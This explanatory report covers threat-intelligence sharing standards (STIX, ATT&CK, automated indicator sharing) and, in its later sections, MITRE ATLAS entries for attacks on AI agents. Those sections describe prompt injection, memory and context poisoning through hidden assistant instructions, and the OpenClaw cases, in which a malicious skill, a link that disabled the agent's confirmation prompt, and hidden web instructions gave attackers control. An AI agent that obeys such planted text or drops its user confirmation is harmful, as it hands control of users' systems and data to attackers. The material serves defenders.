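MITRE publishes each release as STIX data in a public GitHub repository, and this lets a threat feed cite a technique without copying the catalogue. If the ten-minute contact in the accountant's case looks like ordinary web traffic, it fits Application Layer Protocol, T1071. The manufacturer would add an attack pattern to its bundle with this reference:

```json
"external_references": [
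  { "source_name": "mitre-attack", "external_id": "T1071" }
]
```

It would then link the malware to the attack pattern with a "uses" relationship. A recipient could find every record in its database that cites T1071, whatever words or language the senders used. The reference doesn't identify the attacker, since many groups share techniques. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an intrusion from techniques alone.

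ATT&CK's identifiers can change. Until 2020 it had no sub-techniques, and some entries were far broader than others. An article published by Tripwire, a security company, criticised the catalogue's ad hoc structure and called for an approach that was more science than art. MITRE later added sub-techniques, which brought the entries to more similar levels of detail, but it also renumbered many of them. PowerShell, for instance, is T1086 in the 2017 report and T1059.001 in *CTI-HAL*.

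When MITRE replaces an entry, it marks the old one as revoked and links it to the new one. When it drops an entry without replacing it, it marks the entry as deprecated. Both kinds normally stay in the STIX data, so software can still interpret an old report if its developers have programmed it to follow the links from revoked entries. MITRE makes these decisions itself. In February 2026 it formed an advisory council with members from companies, government and universities, but gave it no governing authority (MITRE, 2026).

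### New detection objects in version 18

Each ATT&CK technique used to have a text field for detection advice, along with a list of data sources. Version 18 replaced this with two kinds of linked object, detection strategies and analytics (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2025). A detection strategy sets out a general approach to detecting a technique, and an analytic gives the logic for a particular platform (Kovacs, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). MITRE also revised the data components, which name the kinds of record a defender needs to collect, such as "Process Creation".

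Version 18 had 691 detection strategies for Enterprise, equal to the combined number of techniques (216) and sub-techniques (475). It also had 1,739 analytics, or about 2.5 per strategy. Version 20 has 703 strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Having a strategy for a technique does not guarantee that defenders can detect it, because some techniques look almost the same as normal use.

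The new structure is easier for software to process than a paragraph of advice, but programs that relied on the old fields needed changes. MITRE's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* quotes Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, calling the change the most significant update to the defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things and changes to STIX".

### The cost of splitting Defense Evasion

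In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Stealth now covers avoiding detection, for example by disguising a file, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking defences.

Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how the change affects customers who use the company's software to search logs and raise alerts.

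| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion, TA0005 | Stealth, which keeps TA0005, or Defense Impairment, TA0112; a few techniques moved to other tactics |
| Impair Defenses, T1562, and its sub-techniques T1562.001 and T1562.006 | Disable or Modify Tools, T1685 |
| The other sub-techniques of T1562 | New identifiers under Defense Impairment |

Suppose a firm has written a rule that raises an alert when someone switches off antivirus software, and has tagged it TA0005 and T1562.001. The rule still works after the update, but its tags are out of date. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to correct their own by hand. Replacing T1562.001 with T1685 is simple. Choosing the new tactic takes more judgement, because someone has to decide for each rule whether the behaviour is hiding or sabotage. Switching off antivirus software is sabotage, so TA0005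 becomes TA0112.

The firm's past alerts are also a problem, because each one keeps the tags its rule had at the time. If the firm gets ten alerts a month for hiding and ten for disabled defences, the monthly total on a chart of TA0005 alerts drops from 20 to 10 once the firm corrects its rules, even though the intruders' behaviour hasn't changed. Elastic suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112, which restores the total of 20 but doesn't separate the old alerts into the two new tactics.

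Reusing TA0005 made the change riskier than the renumbering of PowerShell. A search for PowerShell's new number misses records with the old one, but a search for TA0005 finds old records that mean something else. A STIX external reference has no dedicated field for the ATT&CK version, so a recipient who gets TA0005 in a feed has to guess its meaning from the date, and will guess wrong if the sender hasn't updated yet.

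### Coverage is not security

In a 2022 survey that MITRE cites, more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. Firms commonly lay the techniques out in a grid, with a column for each tactic, and colour in those they can detect. Managers and vendors can easily mistake the share of coloured cells for a measure of safety.

The design paper warns against this and calls complete coverage unrealistic. Its example is `ipconfig.exe`, a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network, which ATT&CK lists as System Network Configuration Discovery, but technicians also run it all the time. An alert for every use would give analysts too many false alarms, so Strom and colleagues suggest that recording each use may be enough. A rule for `ipconfig.exe` also misses an intruder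 who gets the same information from a PowerShell command, yet a firm could colour in the technique's cell based on that rule alone.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since examined this on Windows. Its *Blog Posts* summarise a case study of 144 rules in Sigma, a common format for log-based detection, which found that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the detection is. Another study used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, and found that rules can cover a high share of techniques but still miss some of the ways of carrying them out (procedures). The Center proposes scoring coverage of procedures separately, along with the quality of each rule. This would give a more accurate score, but defenders can't list every procedure in advance.

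### How far analysts agree

A shared identifier helps only if analysts choose the same one for the same behaviour. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90% of sentences and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

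Such measurements are recent. When Della Penna and colleagues reviewed earlier collections of reports labelled by people, they found none that gave a figure for agreement. Three from 2026 are fairly close together:

- Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two people label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 65 of the techniques reached the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set.
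- *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) gives 0.67, on a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Its two annotators had an easier task, since they judged 147 existing technique labels and did not have to choose from the whole catalogue.
- *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives 0.76 for trained annotators with written guidelines, before anyone settled their disagreements.

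By the usual convention, these values count as "substantial" agreement. But Ryan and colleagues reached theirs only after the annotators had reviewed 981 sentences with low agreement, and they left out sub-techniques, which would have added hundreds of choices. Half of their techniques occur five times or fewer in the collection, so the figures for those are based on very few examples. Some disagreement arises because about 40% of the labelled sentences describe more than one technique, and an analyst in a hurry may record only the most obvious.

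MITRE's guidance addresses some of these problems. Strom and colleagues tell analysts to record every technique that applies, to use the broader technique when a report is too vague for a sub-technique, and not to assume details, such as that web traffic used the standard port. Agreement between real threat feeds is probably lower than in the three studies, because analysts at different companies may not work from common instructions as the studies' annotators did.

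## What automated sharing achieved, 2015 to 2026

A common standard should increase sharing, because each new member has to convert its data to and from only one format and analysts don't have to retype addresses. The US government has publicly tested this idea for ten years. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, gave companies legal protection when they share indicators with the government or each other. The next year, the Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary service that sends indicators in STIX over TAXII. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs it.

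### Automated Indicator Sharing in numbers

The department's inspector general reviews the programme every two years. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column also includes defensive measures, such as rules for blocking a threat.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
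|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Membership nearly tripled in four years, then halved in one. By 2024 AIS had 105 participants, one more than in its first year.

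Single contributors explain most of the swings in volume. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022, and the yearly total fell by 92%. In March 2024 a private security platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one, more than 4 million indicators in each. All other contributors together therefore supplied at most about 2.3 million of the year's 10.3 million indicators. That total seems to be the sum of the collections, so an indicator placed in both probably counts twice.

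DHS OIG (2020) and DHS OIG (2022) both found growth in participants and indicators but limited progress on the quality of the information. A joint report by several inspectors general, summarised by Mondaq, criticised AIS for offering only "one all-inclusive feed". It also found that federal agencies were reluctant to pass on what they received, sometimes because they feared disrupting an operation.

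It is hard to tell whether participants benefited. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 of them for their views and got ten replies, all from private organisations. Those ten found the service useful, but participants that ignore the feed are unlikely to have replied. CISA puts the running cost at $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

### Little overlap and long delays

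Researchers have compared other sharing channels more closely than AIS. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, including both free and paid feeds. It covered most of them from December 2017 to July 2018.

One of their measures tells a buyer how much a feed would add to one the buyer already has:

differential contribution of A to B = (indicators in A but not in B) / (indicators in A)

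If feed A lists 1,000 addresses and 200 of them are also in feed B, A's differential contribution for a firm that already receives B is 800 / 1,000, or 0.8. Li and colleagues found that a few feeds overlapped a lot, but most overlapped little, and most indicators appeared in only one feed. Data collected two years apart gave much the same result. Feeds also varied widely in size. Among feeds of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, one listed 361,004 addresses and another listed 1,572.

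The low overlap between feeds may mean that they cover different parts of the internet, in which case combining them is worthwhile. It may also mean that each feed catches so few attacks that even the combination misses most of them. Li and colleagues found support for the first explanation and also reported limited coverage, so both probably apply. They also found enough false positives to make automatic blocking risky, since a wrong address in a blocklist can cut a firm off from a legitimate site.

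Many feeds also gave no date when a new address would stop being dangerous, so the researchers assumed each one stayed dangerous for 30 days. Customers have to make the same kind of guess, even with STIX data if the producer left out the optional end date.

Paid feeds had the overlap problem too. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors and found almost no indicators in common. Even for 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the second vendor listed it a month later on average, which is a long delay for an IP address.

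The same researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and few seemed troubled by small volumes or poor coverage. They cared more about saving their analysts' time. A vendor that sends twenty well-explained warnings may suit such a customer better than one that sends twenty thousand addresses, although the second vendor would rank far higher by number of indicators.

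### What producers put into STIX

These comparisons cover feeds in any format. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined STIX specifically, using about 6 million STIX 1 and STIX 2 objects that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023.

Sharing had grown, but from a low base. The sources produced an average of 2,063 unique objects a day, while AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus software, registered over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. The comparison is rough, because one web address can serve thousands of programs. Duplicates also inflated the totals. Nearly 38% of the objects from a single provider repeated its own data, and at the worst provider the share was almost 69%. Only about 4% were duplicates across providers, consistent with the low overlap Li and colleagues found.

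Speed depended on the kind of data. About 72% of URLs reached the STIX sources no later than they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and links with many antivirus programs. Malware signatures came much later. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (Lekssays, Sencar and Yu, 2025) summarizes the study as finding delays of 43 to 109 days for objects other than URLs. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, so a signature that arrives six weeks late will often describe malware that is no longer in use.

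The richest parts of the standard went largely unused. Malware signatures and URLs made up more than 90% of the data, and 19% of the threat actor data contained incorrect information. Only 0.09% of indicators contained a rule that security software could run to detect an attack. Lekssays and colleagues also report that the collection had no relationship objects linking domain objects. STIX 1's nested structure may partly explain this, but without links a recipient can't tell which malware uses an address.

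These are public sources, and private groups may exchange better data. The 2024 study can't settle that.

### Prose inside the machine-readable format

Over half of the Indicator objects that Jin and colleagues examined held their information as narrative text, which an analyst still has to read. None of these studies measured what share of all threat intelligence is written as prose, but security companies still publish much of their most detailed work as reports and blog posts. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) write in *The CTI Echo Chamber* that understanding of how attackers and victims have changed over time is fragmented because structured datasets are lacking.

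Language models offer a way to convert this material. Lekssays and colleagues built AZERG, a tool that turns a written report into STIX in four steps, using models they trained for each step. It finds the entities worth recording, decides what type each one is, identifies which pairs are related, and names each relationship. To train and test the models, they labelled 141 reports by hand, marking 4,011 entities and 2,075 relationships.

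They scored each step with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AZERG's F1 scores for the four steps were 84%, 88%, 95% and 85%. If F1 were a probability, which it isn't, and mistakes at each step were independent, a record would get through all four steps correctly only about 60% of the time. Because errors accumulate, AZERG has an expert check the output of each step before the next begins.

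One passage in the paper, describing how the malware DodgeBox encrypts its settings, shows why that is necessary. An analyst should record only DodgeBox, but AZERG's model also listed two names for the encryption method and a variable called "Config". Three general-purpose models made similar mistakes. AZERG also leaves most fields of each object empty, so an analyst who wants an expiry date or a confidence value has to add it.

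A finished report is easier to start from than raw evidence, because its author has already decided what matters. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, September 2026) tested three newer models on the earlier stage, where a victim has only raw evidence. It also reviews 123 academic papers, of which only 16 deal with producing and sharing intelligence from an organisation's own data.

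The researchers ran malware in a monitored environment and asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 to identify the indicators in the logs. The models found only 25% to 31% of the 1,472 indicators across 45 logs, and 51% to 78% of what they reported was correct. Their F1 scores were under 40%, far below AZERG's scores on finished reports. A simple rule that reported every file and setting the malware had touched found all the indicators, but only 41% of what it reported was correct.

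Given an analyst's findings on four intrusions, each model wrote STIX 2.1 files that a standard software library could read. The files included every technique and indicator in the findings, but the models also added links that the findings didn't support.

| Model | Correct links found, of 38 | Unsupported links added | Share of its links unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 14 | 29% |
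| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 29 | 43% |
| GLM 5.2 | 38 | 35 | 48% |

A program that checks only the format would accept all of these files. The sample is small, and better models or a second checking pass may well reduce the errors. For now, automated conversion could fill the gap in relationships that Jin and colleagues found, but a good part of the added links could be wrong.

### The Global Signal Exchange

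Sharing has a more encouraging record in fraud prevention. The Global Signal Exchange collects signals about scams, such as the web addresses of fraudulent shops, and passes them between companies that can act on them. Google's *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* announced it as a partnership between Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation, whose data platform already held over 40 million signals. The total later passed 700 million, about 60% of them reportedly new to the organisations that received them. By July 2026 the exchange carried more than 1.3 billion data points, according to Cifas (2026), a British fraud prevention service that joined that month.

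That is more than a thirtyfold increase, in years when AIS had fewer members than in 2018. However, AIS counts what participants share in one year, while the exchange appears to count everything it has accumulated. A large supplier can also raise the total quickly, as happened at AIS in 2024.

The 60% figure is more informative than the billion, because a signal the recipient already has adds nothing. It is also roughly what one would expect given the low overlap between threat feeds, where each company sees attacks that the others miss. But a new signal can still be wrong, and no accuracy figure was published with the count.

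The exchange has features that AIS lacked. It began with a large collection of signals, so early members had something to receive, and Google could use the signals across its own services. Some member companies can take scams offline, which gives senders a reason to report them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues chose it as the model for their proposed exchange for information about AI agents that attack computer systems.

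It remains an exception in its field. A study by Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, examined 37 platforms for joint analysis of fraud data, according to SecurityBrief US. In the study, 91% of anti-fraud leaders called sharing across borders essential, yet most platforms stayed within one country. PPC Land, covering the same research, names liability as one reason. If a shared signal leads someone to take down an honest business's website, it may be unclear who has to pay.

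### Format, trust, law and staff

The format helped move indicators quickly and in large numbers. A single platform could add millions of indicators to AIS within months, far more than people could have entered by hand, and many URLs reached public STIX sources on the day they appeared elsewhere. The long delays affect data that someone must analyse first, and TAXII can't shorten that analysis because it happens before anything is sent.

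AIS membership fell from 304 in 2020 to 88 in 2023, even though the programme offered machine-readable data in a common format in both years. The inspector general found that CISA had done too little to recruit new members. This failure of staffing and management left the programme dependent on whichever large contributor was taking part at the time.

Practitioners who share threat intelligence also rank format low among their difficulties. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 of them at five organisations. Seven named translation between formats as a problem, while 17 named the risk of exposing private information about people or the organisation. Ten found it hard to match behaviour to TTPs. Only three used language models to analyse their logs. All 18 worked in organisations with threat intelligence teams, so the survey may understate how much a format like STIX deters smaller firms.

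Many security companies that could share threat intelligence don't. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) planted distinctive network indicators in programs and watched for them as the programs passed between security companies. Vasan and colleagues cite their finding that 67% of vendors analyse threats and only 17% share intelligence. Vendors that analyse threats already have intelligence to share, so a missing file format is unlikely to be what stops most of them from sharing it. They also sell intelligence, which gives them a reason not to share it.

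The effect of legal protection is harder to judge. The 2015 Act was in force throughout the years when AIS lost most of its members, so protection alone was not enough to keep them. The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it only through temporary funding measures, and it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is in force only until 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

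The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the renewal to ban government pressure over online speech, a demand unrelated to indicators or formats.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies share intelligence. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act lost its long-term authorisation, but he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is one person's impression, and his members had already decided to share, but it is consistent with the idea that the law matters most to newcomers. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money, so a fall in government warnings since 2025 is weak evidence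 of the law's effect.

### Lessons for a new type of indicator

Indicators for rogue AI agents would probably come from few producers, because only AI providers and hosting companies can see much of the evidence. The AIS figures show how fragile sharing is when it depends on so few. If an exchange published each producer's share of the total, recipients could at least see that dependence before a producer left. The exchange should also report how many indicators were new to recipients, how many were wrong and how late they arrived. Li and colleagues had to work out such measures from outside, years after the feeds began.

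Producers tend to leave optional fields empty, so a new record type needs a few required fields, including a value that software can match and a date after which a match is no longer meaningful. Free text can accompany these fields but shouldn't replace them. When a language model fills in the record, each link should point to the evidence behind it, as Vasan and colleagues recommend, so that a recipient can check the claim as well as the syntax.

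Senders will also need to know in advance what to remove. When Vasan and colleagues told the models to protect the victim's privacy above all, the models missed at most three of 92 identifying details, but one of them also deleted 50 harmless ones. When told to keep the report useful, they missed between three and ten. Some details are both private and useful, such as an internal address that marks the intruder's route. A stolen API key would be another, since it identifies both the customer who lost it and the agent using it. The members of an exchange have to agree on a rule for whether privacy or usefulness matters more in such cases, because better software won't settle that question.

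Shared records also need to reach the right people. *DisCTI* (Wijitrisnanto, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 2% of records on a MISP platform for private companies have a tag for the industry they concern, so a bank and a hospital must search the same records. The paper's model assigned industries with an average F1 of 0.89 on 872 records that people had already tagged, so software could do much of this sorting. For records about AI agents, the useful tag might be the type of company that can act on them, such as a hosting firm or a payment service.

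Legal definitions may need revision before any of this begins. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's existing terms could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An agent that acts without anyone's instruction is even less familiar, and a company's lawyers may hesitate to treat the agent's wallet address as a cyber threat indicator until legislation or a regulator makes clear that they can.

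## Extending the standards to attacks on AI systems, 2020 to 2026

The first attempts to extend these standards to AI treated AI systems as targets. An attack on an AI system may leave none of the traces that ATT&CK describes. For example, an attacker can make a camera's software misidentify an object by putting a printed pattern on it, without breaking into any computer. Planting false examples in a public dataset may also corrupt a model without touching its owner's network. A STIX attack pattern could describe either attack in prose, but analysts had no shared names for them.

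### From the 2020 matrix to monthly releases

MITRE, Microsoft and several other companies published a first list, the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, in October 2020. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021, with its own website. According to MITRE (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics in that release came directly from ATT&CK.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
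|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | No figure | 13 |
| Autumn 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The first two rows are MITRE's own counts. The third comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. Later totals are harder to establish because ATLAS now changes so often, and a vendor's total is of little use without a release number. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a switch to monthly releases. They also report that a project with 16 partner companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Some of those were probably in the 2025 releases already, so adding them to the table's totals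 would probably count some twice.

Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026), two of which have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers gaining access to the model through a public API, a product that uses it, or the machine that holds it. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. ATLAS also had 16 tactics in 2021, but the list has since changed. Four of the current tactics have creation dates of October 2023 or later. MITRE added the newest, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. MITRE's description of that tactic singles out AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

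The other 14 tactics each carry a reference to their ATT&CK counterpart, so that software can move between the catalogues. One reference is now wrong because ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic still points to TA0005, which has been the ID for Stealth since ATT&CK split its own Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026. If an attacker switches off an agent's security features, a program that follows this reference will file the attack under Stealth, even though the attacker is impairing defences rather than hiding.

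ATT&CK and ATLAS have also begun to overlap. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese trade site, reports that version 20 of ATT&CK added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. ATLAS already had an entry for it, AML.T0051. One firm may now tag an attack with the ATLAS number and another with an ATT&CK number, so a recipient who searches for only one will miss records tagged with the other.

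### The maturity field

ATT&CK admits a technique mainly because an intruder has used it. ATLAS could not have grown on that rule, since researchers invent many attacks on AI before any criminal tries them. In autumn 2025 MITRE therefore gave each technique a maturity level:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
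- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

A technique and its sub-techniques can have different levels. In release 2026.07, for example, gathering an organisation's public AI files is rated Realized, but the sub-technique for collecting public datasets is only Demonstrated. Users of the ATLAS website can filter the matrix by level, so a bank with little time might begin with the techniques rated Realized.

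That would be a reasonable start, though it is easy to infer too much from the field. A single incident is enough for a technique to be rated Realized, so the level doesn't show how common an attack is. A technique rated Demonstrated may also be widely used by criminals whose victims haven't reported it.

### Fourteen agent techniques, or fifteen

The release that introduced the maturity field also added the first large group of techniques specific to agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked on them with MITRE and counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques, while MITRE's list of additions for the release has 15. The techniques follow a recognisable order of attack.

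An attacker first finds out what tools the agent has, what knowledge its makers built in, and what events trigger it. The attacker can then change the agent's settings or the text it works from. Other entries cover taking passwords from the agent's configuration or from the documents it can search, collecting data from the services it connects to, and sending the data out through the agent's tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

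Few of these steps require malware. If an agent is allowed to read customer files and send email, an attacker who can influence it needs only those two permissions to steal the files. The manufacturer in the false invoice example could look for a strange program contacting a foreign server every ten minutes, but an agent sending an email is normal, so the defender has to work out why the agent sent it.

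### How context poisoning works

Context poisoning (AML.T0080) shows why that is difficult. A language model works only from its weights and its context, the text it is given, and retains nothing between conversations. An assistant seems to remember its user because its scaffold saves notes in a database and adds them to the context when a new conversation begins. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating the context so that the agent's behaviour changes persistently.

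In one form of the attack, the attacker gets an instruction into the saved notes, and it affects every later conversation that uses them. According to MITRE's *Memory*, users control such notes through ordinary conversation, for instance by asking an assistant to remember a preference, so an injected prompt can do the same. In the other form, the instruction stays in a single conversation thread. According to MITRE's *Thread*, a poisoned thread can affect several people if they share it, and the instruction lasts longer as models become able to read more text at once.

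Companies have tried the first form for advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found buttons that also include a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Suppose a visitor clicks one on a software vendor's site in March and the assistant saves the instruction as a note. In June the visitor asks which accounting program to buy, and the assistant recommends that vendor because of the note. The log of the June conversation contains an ordinary question and a plausible answer. An investigator can trace the recommendation to the button only if the system recorded where each note came from.

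This technique's maturity depends on who counts as a threat actor. MITRE rated it Demonstrated in a report dated 9 February 2026, and Microsoft published its findings the next day. If a company that manipulates assistants to win customers is a threat actor, the technique was already Realized. However, Microsoft describes attempts to plant notes, and such attempts don't always succeed.

### The OpenClaw investigation

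MITRE's rating came from its first rapid investigation of an agent. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people share. MITRE (2026) examined four cases from a ten-day period in January and February.

| Date | What the researchers did | Result |
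|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Access to stored credentials and full control of the agent's container |
| 26 January | Shared a skill with a malicious prompt hidden in it | A way to run any code on a user's system; over 4,000 downloads in an hour, helped by flaws in an API |
| 1 February | Built a web page that changes the agent's settings when a user follows a link | Control of the host computer after one click |
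| 3 February | Hid instructions in a web page for the agent to read | An agent that keeps taking orders from a remote server |

The container in the first row is an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. To escape it, the one-click attack first changed a setting so that the agent no longer asked its user for confirmation.

MITRE broke each case into steps, assigned an ATLAS technique to each step, and joined the techniques into a graph of the routes an attacker can take. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls techniques that appear on several routes "chokepoint techniques". They are good places for a defender to intervene, because blocking one closes several routes. Prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration came up most often.

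Four cases are not enough to support the word "likeliest" in that title. Security researchers carried out all four, and they tend to choose attacks that are new or make a good demonstration. A criminal might exploit only the open control panels. MITRE's recommendations are also least developed where they would help most. It lists the mitigation for configuration changes, one of its three common techniques, as "Still Under Investigation".

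MITRE reports finding seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table lists 14 techniques without marking which seven are new, and at least six of the 14, including context poisoning, were in the autumn 2025 release. MITRE also writes that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". Most likely, OpenClaw prompted MITRE to catalogue seven methods that could work against other agents too. The table's entries that are not in the list of agent techniques added in 2025 include Escape to Host, which means breaking out of the container, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

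The investigation did show that ATLAS could describe attacks on a new agent within days. OpenClaw's own developers have since used the same terms in *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, so defenders don't have to translate between it and the investigation. The document describes threats to the agent, its messaging connections and its skills marketplace, and invites outsiders to propose further attack chains.

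### Gaps in memory, tools and MCP

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, listed areas that ATLAS did not cover well enough. These included agents' memory, chains of tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. ATLAS has entries relevant to all three, but it covers some more fully than others.

**MCP** is the gap closest to being filled. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) names MCP and covers attackers who compromise a harmless tool by altering its description or parameters, hiding code in it, or redirecting its output. A tool that was malicious when it was published fits better under ATLAS's techniques for supply chain compromise, where MITRE put the poisoned OpenClaw skill.

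ATLAS had a sub-technique for attacks on memory before the Alliance's list appeared. It describes memory as a user-specific database that fills up through conversation, which fits a chat assistant. OpenClaw, however, stores web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each item and no expiry date. Several agents may also share one memory, so a single poisoned note could spread to all of them. Analysts can interpret the current entry broadly enough to cover this, but they might do so in different ways.

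The standards still largely lack a way to describe attacks that chain an agent's tools together. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers leaving malicious content where one of an agent's tools will retrieve it, and another technique covers sending data out through a tool. An analyst can cite both for an attack in which an agent reads a poisoned document and then emails a customer list to a stranger. But neither definition fits an attack in which no tool or document is poisoned and the harm comes from combining a permitted search, a permitted file conversion and a permitted upload. That harm depends on the order of the calls, which a list of techniques doesn't record.

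Attack Flow, a format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, can record the order of steps in an attack. A third party's flow file for the last OpenClaw case, *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, describes how one web page led to a lasting change in the agent's instructions. The file also lists the actor as "HiddenLayer", the security firm whose researchers demonstrated the attack, so a program that collects actor names from such files could list the firm as an attacker.

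D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, links attack techniques to the digital objects they touch, such as files, processes and network traffic. It does not yet link context poisoning, tool poisoning or tool data poisoning to any such objects. These techniques have names and numbers, but defenders have to look elsewhere to learn how to detect them.

### Prompts as indicators

Defenders can look for the malicious prompt itself. Security researcher Thomas Roccia calls patterns in prompts that point to an attack "indicators of prompt compromise". Roccia's open-source tool NOVA checks prompts for keywords and similarity of meaning, and asks a language model to judge them.

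None of the observable types in STIX 2.1 is a prompt. Whether STIX can describe a malicious prompt therefore depends on how the prompt travels. Microsoft's recommendation poisoning travels in a web address, which is an observable, so a standard pattern can catch it:

```text
[url:value MATCHES
  '^https://assistant[.]example/[?]q=.*remember.*trusted']
```

This matches a link that opens a fictional assistant with a request containing "remember" and, later, "trusted". The producer can add an end date and link the indicator to an attack pattern that cites AML.T0080, just as the manufacturer cited T1071 for its malware. If the prompt arrives by email, the pattern can test the text of the message instead. If a user types the prompt into a chat window or a tool returns it to an agent, the producer needs an extension definition that creates a new observable type, and the recipient needs software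 that supports it.

The pattern is also weak. A company can avoid it by writing "keep in mind" and "reliable", or by switching to French. The pattern would also flag a student's link that asks for help to remember which sources a teacher trusted. On Bianco's pyramid, the wording of a prompt belongs near the bottom with file hashes, because an attacker can change it with no effort.

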